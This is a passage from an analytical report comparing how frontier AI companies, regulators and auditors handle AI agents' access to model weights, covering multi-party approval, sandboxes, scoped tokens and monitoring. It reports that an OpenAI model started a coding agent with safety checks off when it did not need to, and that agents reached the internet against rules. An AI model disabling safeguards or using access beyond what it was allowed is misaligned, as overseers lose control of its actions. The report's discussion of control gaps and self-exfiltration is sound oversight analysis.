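| xAI | Not stated (August 2025) | Not stated (August 2025) | Not stated (August 2025) | Not stated (August 2025) | Not stated (August 2025) |

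Anthropic and OpenAI both put time limits on an employee's approved access to weights, but neither describes credentials that cover only a named operation on a named checkpoint. Anthropic does not say whether the machines where engineers write code are outside the environments that hold its weights. OpenAI isolates the code that models write, and seems to keep at least some weights in its research clusters.

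Anthropic also relies on weight security in its argument about misaligned models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists weight security among the "blocking interventions" for models used inside the company, along with sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers that stop harmful actions. The passage takes up less than one of the report's 186 pages.

OpenAI has described agents using staff access but has not stated what access they should have. In the July account of its long-running model, OpenAI says the model started a second coding agent with the safety checks off to use a project-management tool, though it could have used the tool with the checks on. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Agents with that job would probably need to read security logs and probe internal boundaries, so the company will have to decide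 which credentials they may hold.

### OpenAI's governance framework

OpenAI wrote its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It accompanies the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's own rules for severe risks, which can go beyond what the law requires. The short security chapter in the *Frontier Governance Framework* groups its controls under four headings.

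OpenAI says it protects weights it has not released to the public with encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, and access controls such as multi-party approval and detailed logging. So OpenAI was still describing its 2024 approval rule as current practice two months before the July intrusion. But it mentions multi-party approval only as an example of an access control, so it is unclear whether every request for weights needs a second person's approval.

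OpenAI also limits "interface access to model parameters" to authorized personnel, reviews who has that access, and rate-limits it. None of the other five companies comes as close to describing a weight-access interface it already uses. OpenAI doesn't list the operations the interface allows. It might return only a model's answers, or it might let a researcher read individual layers, which could reveal the weights piece by piece. Ruth would presumably count as authorized personnel, and an agent in her session would have the same interface.

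OpenAI's heading on insider threats covers screening and training for employees and contractors, and monitoring for unusual activity. Under the same heading, OpenAI also says it runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default". This placement suggests that OpenAI sees a model as a possible insider, though it never calls one that.

In the month OpenAI published this framework, agents in its research environment were reaching the internet against the rules. The package service was an exception to the default restriction. OpenAI's description was accurate as far as it went, but an outsider could not have learned from it how much depended on that service. A control marked "in place" in the table may therefore have exceptions whose importance outsiders cannot judge.

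The fourth heading covers testing, including attacks by hired testers and two standard security audits, SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. These audits check a company's security controls in general. They would be useful for protecting weights if the auditors examined the checkpoint store and the accounts that can open it, but OpenAI does not say whether they did.

### Google DeepMind's security levels

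Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) sets capability thresholds and recommends a security level for models that reach each one.

| Level | When Google recommends it | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| 2+ | A model gives substantial help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation | Insider-risk teams, background checks, sandboxes for untrusted inputs |
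| 3 | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Measures to prevent unilateral access and data theft |
| 4 | AI can fully do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Isolation of model weights, stronger data-center security |

Google uses RAND's level numbers and its goals for each level, but not its lists of concrete measures. Google's level 3 therefore doesn't necessarily include RAND's rules that staff may not make their own copies of the weights and that a new full copy needs several approvals. Google writes that each level "may include" the measures in the table, and it can also accept weaker security that it judges adequate, for instance because others apply the same security to similar models. For level 4, Google emphasizes that the whole field has to adopt the same protection.

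At level 2+, the rule that untrusted inputs be handled in sandboxes would help most with staff agents. If it covered the code library that Ruth's script imports, her agent would read the library in a sandbox with few useful credentials. Background checks and insider-risk teams are designed for people rather than agents.

The measures closest to two-party authorization begin at level 3, and Google does not seem to have reached the threshold for that level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development as a whole. The framework doesn't yet commit Google to requiring a second approver, but Google may require one anyway, since it notes that its actual security may often exceed the recommended levels.

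Google is more explicit about agents in *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026), which describes a plan to treat an untrusted agent like a rogue employee who already has access to the office. Google grants an agent more permissions as it proves reliable, and uses other AI systems to supervise it and block actions if needed. The company tested a monitoring prototype on a million coding-agent tasks and found that most flagged events came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, not hostile intent. An agent without hostile intent could still open a checkpoint by mistake. Shah and Flynn do not mention weights or explain which permissions an agent starts with.

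Google also wrote in its framework that measures against theft help prevent a model from copying itself out, but noted that RAND had not designed its levels for that case. Together, the two documents come closer than the other companies' statements to treating an agent as having its own access, separate from its user's, but they don't specify whether Google's weight store can distinguish an agent from its user.

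In a review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organization GovAI welcomes level 2+ because insider threats are a growing concern. The review's main criticisms are that Google doesn't specify who can block a deployment, when outside experts will take part, or what they will receive.

### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Chinese developers

The other three companies describe their protection of weights in general terms. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta promised to limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team and to protect it from hacking and theft. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from the same month, restricts access to the weights of its most capable models mainly to core research, safety and security teams. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 sets the goal of preventing theft by a motivated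 attacker who doesn't work for a state.

Smaller teams mean fewer sessions through which an agent could reach the weights. But core researchers are likely to use agents heavily, and limiting the number of people with access doesn't stop their agents from using that access.

The usual definition of the problem has the same gap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and defines model weight security as measures to prevent access "by unauthorized actors". When Ruth's agent opens a checkpoint in her session, the store treats the request as coming from an authorized user, so a company could meet this definition in full without considering the agent.

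The twelve companies include Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese developer. Several leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of many of their models. Keeping agents away from weights helps keep them secret only before release or if the company never publishes them, but it can also stop an agent from damaging or altering a checkpoint.

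### What outsiders conclude

The broadest assessment so far found the companies' frameworks vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%. The median was 21% in the category that includes protection against weight theft.

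These scores measure what companies promise in writing. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for making a commitment, without judging how good it was, and they warn that the documents may not reflect what companies do. A company with excellent security and a short framework would score badly. The scores date from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, Google published version 3.1 and OpenAI published its governance framework.

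Stelling and colleagues' comments on wording remain more relevant than their scores. They criticize phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. They also warn that if companies set their standards by comparison with competitors, all of them could weaken together. Both concerns apply to Google's 2026 framework, because its levels "may include" certain measures and it can accept security that matches what others apply.

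In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked for hazards that would remain even if a company had sensible controls. They modeled a generic AI developer whose staff use coding agents, and assumed that it protects weights with some combination of limits on outgoing data, multi-party access, hardware security keys, divided networks and central monitoring. They based this on public material, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, and stress that they do not claim any particular company has all of these controls.

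Readers could easily mistake that baseline for an industry standard. It affected the study's conclusions. Carlucci and colleagues considered a scenario in which data leaks as a side effect of an agent's ordinary work, then dropped it as unrealistic under the assumed controls. The scenario might be realistic at a company without those controls.

The study's most relevant finding is that companies publish a good deal about the systems that enforce access, such as sandboxes and permission checks, but very little about who sets the policy those systems enforce. Carlucci and colleagues argue that an enforcement system is only as strict as its policy, and that the policy can loosen gradually. For example, one team might get an exception for an urgent evaluation and another team might get one the next month, with nobody responsible for withdrawing either. After a year of such exceptions, the weight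 store may still check every request correctly while allowing far more agents in.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had raised its estimate from "very low" in the previous report. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, not because of its safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

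The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers had not tested the weight store or inspected its permissions, so their conclusions are not a verdict on Anthropic's weight security. Their reasoning still matters for weights, because an argument that depends on limited capabilities becomes weaker with each new model. As it weakens, it will matter more whether an agent's credentials can open a checkpoint.

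### Why silence is weak evidence

A company has good reasons not to describe its defenses in detail. A list of exceptions to an approval rule would show an attacker which account to target. Details of how a company trains and stores its models could also help competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was about the speed of research rather than security, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

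Legal risk may also encourage companies to be vague, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. A company that promised "No agent can open the weight store" could break that promise by forgetting one account, while it would be almost impossible to break "We restrict access as appropriate."

Companies without good controls also have reasons to keep quiet, so silence changes the odds only a little. As an illustration, suppose that 60% of companies that separate agents from weights would not mention it, and that 90% of companies that don't separate them would also stay silent. Someone who starts with even odds and then hears nothing should put the chance of separation at

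0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 40%

That is a small drop from 50%, and different assumptions about how secretive companies are would make it smaller or larger.

Companies have less reason to keep a general rule secret than to keep its details secret, so not mentioning a rule is somewhat stronger evidence that they don't have one. Anthropic has named ten of its weight controls and OpenAI has published its approval rule, so both evidently think an outline is safe to share. Stating that staff agents cannot use their users' access to weights would help an attacker very little.

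Jurkovic and colleagues, who were outsiders, saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report. These led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. One example about monitoring is not enough to assume that undisclosed details about weight security are usually bad, but it is a reason not to give companies the benefit of the doubt.

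### What law and audits could reveal

Regulators may already have more information than the public. OpenAI describes its governance framework as the public summary of a safety and security framework for the EU's Code of Practice. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

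The Code's security measures are directly relevant to staff agents. They include keeping a register of every place that stores unreleased weights, explicitly authorizing the software and people that may access the weights, and running models in sandboxes so that they can't copy themselves out. A company may use other measures that achieve the same aims. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks both use the Code's phrase "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which helps explain why parts of them look alike.

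The AI Office could find out whether a company had given an agent its own access to weights by asking for the list of authorized software. The list would reveal less about an agent that uses an employee's session, because only the employee would appear on it. The Office would have to ask separately whether agents can run in sessions that have access to weights. The Code also requires companies to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office, but not to the public. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

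California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against internal and external parties. The law also applies to models that a company uses only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, each violation of a company's own framework can cost up to $1 million, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Companies may redact details to protect security or trade secrets, but they must describe and justify what they remove.

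California's law requires companies to report unauthorized access to model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If an AI agent copied a checkpoint to an outside server and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report it on that ground.

Outside auditors could fill part of the gap if their assignment includes checking whether agents can reach the weights. They would need access to more than documents, which Anthropic has begun to allow. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on October 15 Anthropic announced it had begun giving a six-person METR team nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also provided company hardware and office space, and it cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. It could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and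 colleagues, though it made no redactions. A team with that access to Anthropic's systems might be able to start an agent in an ordinary employee's session and see whether it could reach a checkpoint.

Auditors' accounts create a risk because an agent or attacker might use them to log in. To check permissions, an auditor needs to read the weight store's access list and logs, but not the weights themselves. A token that only allows reading those records would suit this job well.

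Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies give the public totals or redacted indicators and give a designated auditor the full data in confidence. For weights, a company could publish the number of human and automated accounts that can open the weight store, and the number and age of exceptions to its access rules. The auditor would also see the account names and the reason for each exception. The public could then see whether access was growing, without the company revealing to attackers which accounts to target.

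### Where the cases agree and differ

Multi-party authorization is the most common measure. Anthropic and OpenAI report using it, RAND and the SL5 Standard call for it, and Google may add something similar at level 3. Companies already used it against dishonest employees, so its popularity is not evidence that it works well against agents. Rate limits are also common but apply to different things. Anthropic limits the data leaving an environment, OpenAI limits the use of an interface, and the SL5 Standard calls for a hardware limit on each enclave.

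Nobody has announced a working version of the strictest designs, such as an SL5 weight enclave or a device that can run a large model without ever releasing its weights. Google's isolation of weights depends on a threshold that it has not reported reaching. Scoped tokens are already available. NVIDIA's broker limits what an agent can do with a credential, and OpenAI offers its customers short-lived tokens, but none of the six companies has announced that it uses such tokens to keep its own staff's agents out of the weight store.

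The designs differ most in what they restrict. Anthropic restricts employees, so an employee's agent can inherit access to weights only while that employee has an approved grant. OpenAI's newer controls restrict code that models write, so they contain a training run better than an agent used by staff. Google plans to restrict the agent by supervising it and expanding its permissions gradually, so the protection depends on how well the supervisors recognize a harmful action. The SL5 Standard restricts the weights. If no session outside the enclave can open them, it doesn't matter whose session the agent is using.

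The companies also differ in when protection begins. Google's levels 3 and 4 apply once AI can greatly speed up or automate AI research, and Anthropic introduced two-party control with the first model it released under ASL-3. Capability is a reasonable guide to how much a thief would want the weights, but not to when an agent could open them, because much weaker models can already run the one ordinary command needed to read a checkpoint through Ruth's session.
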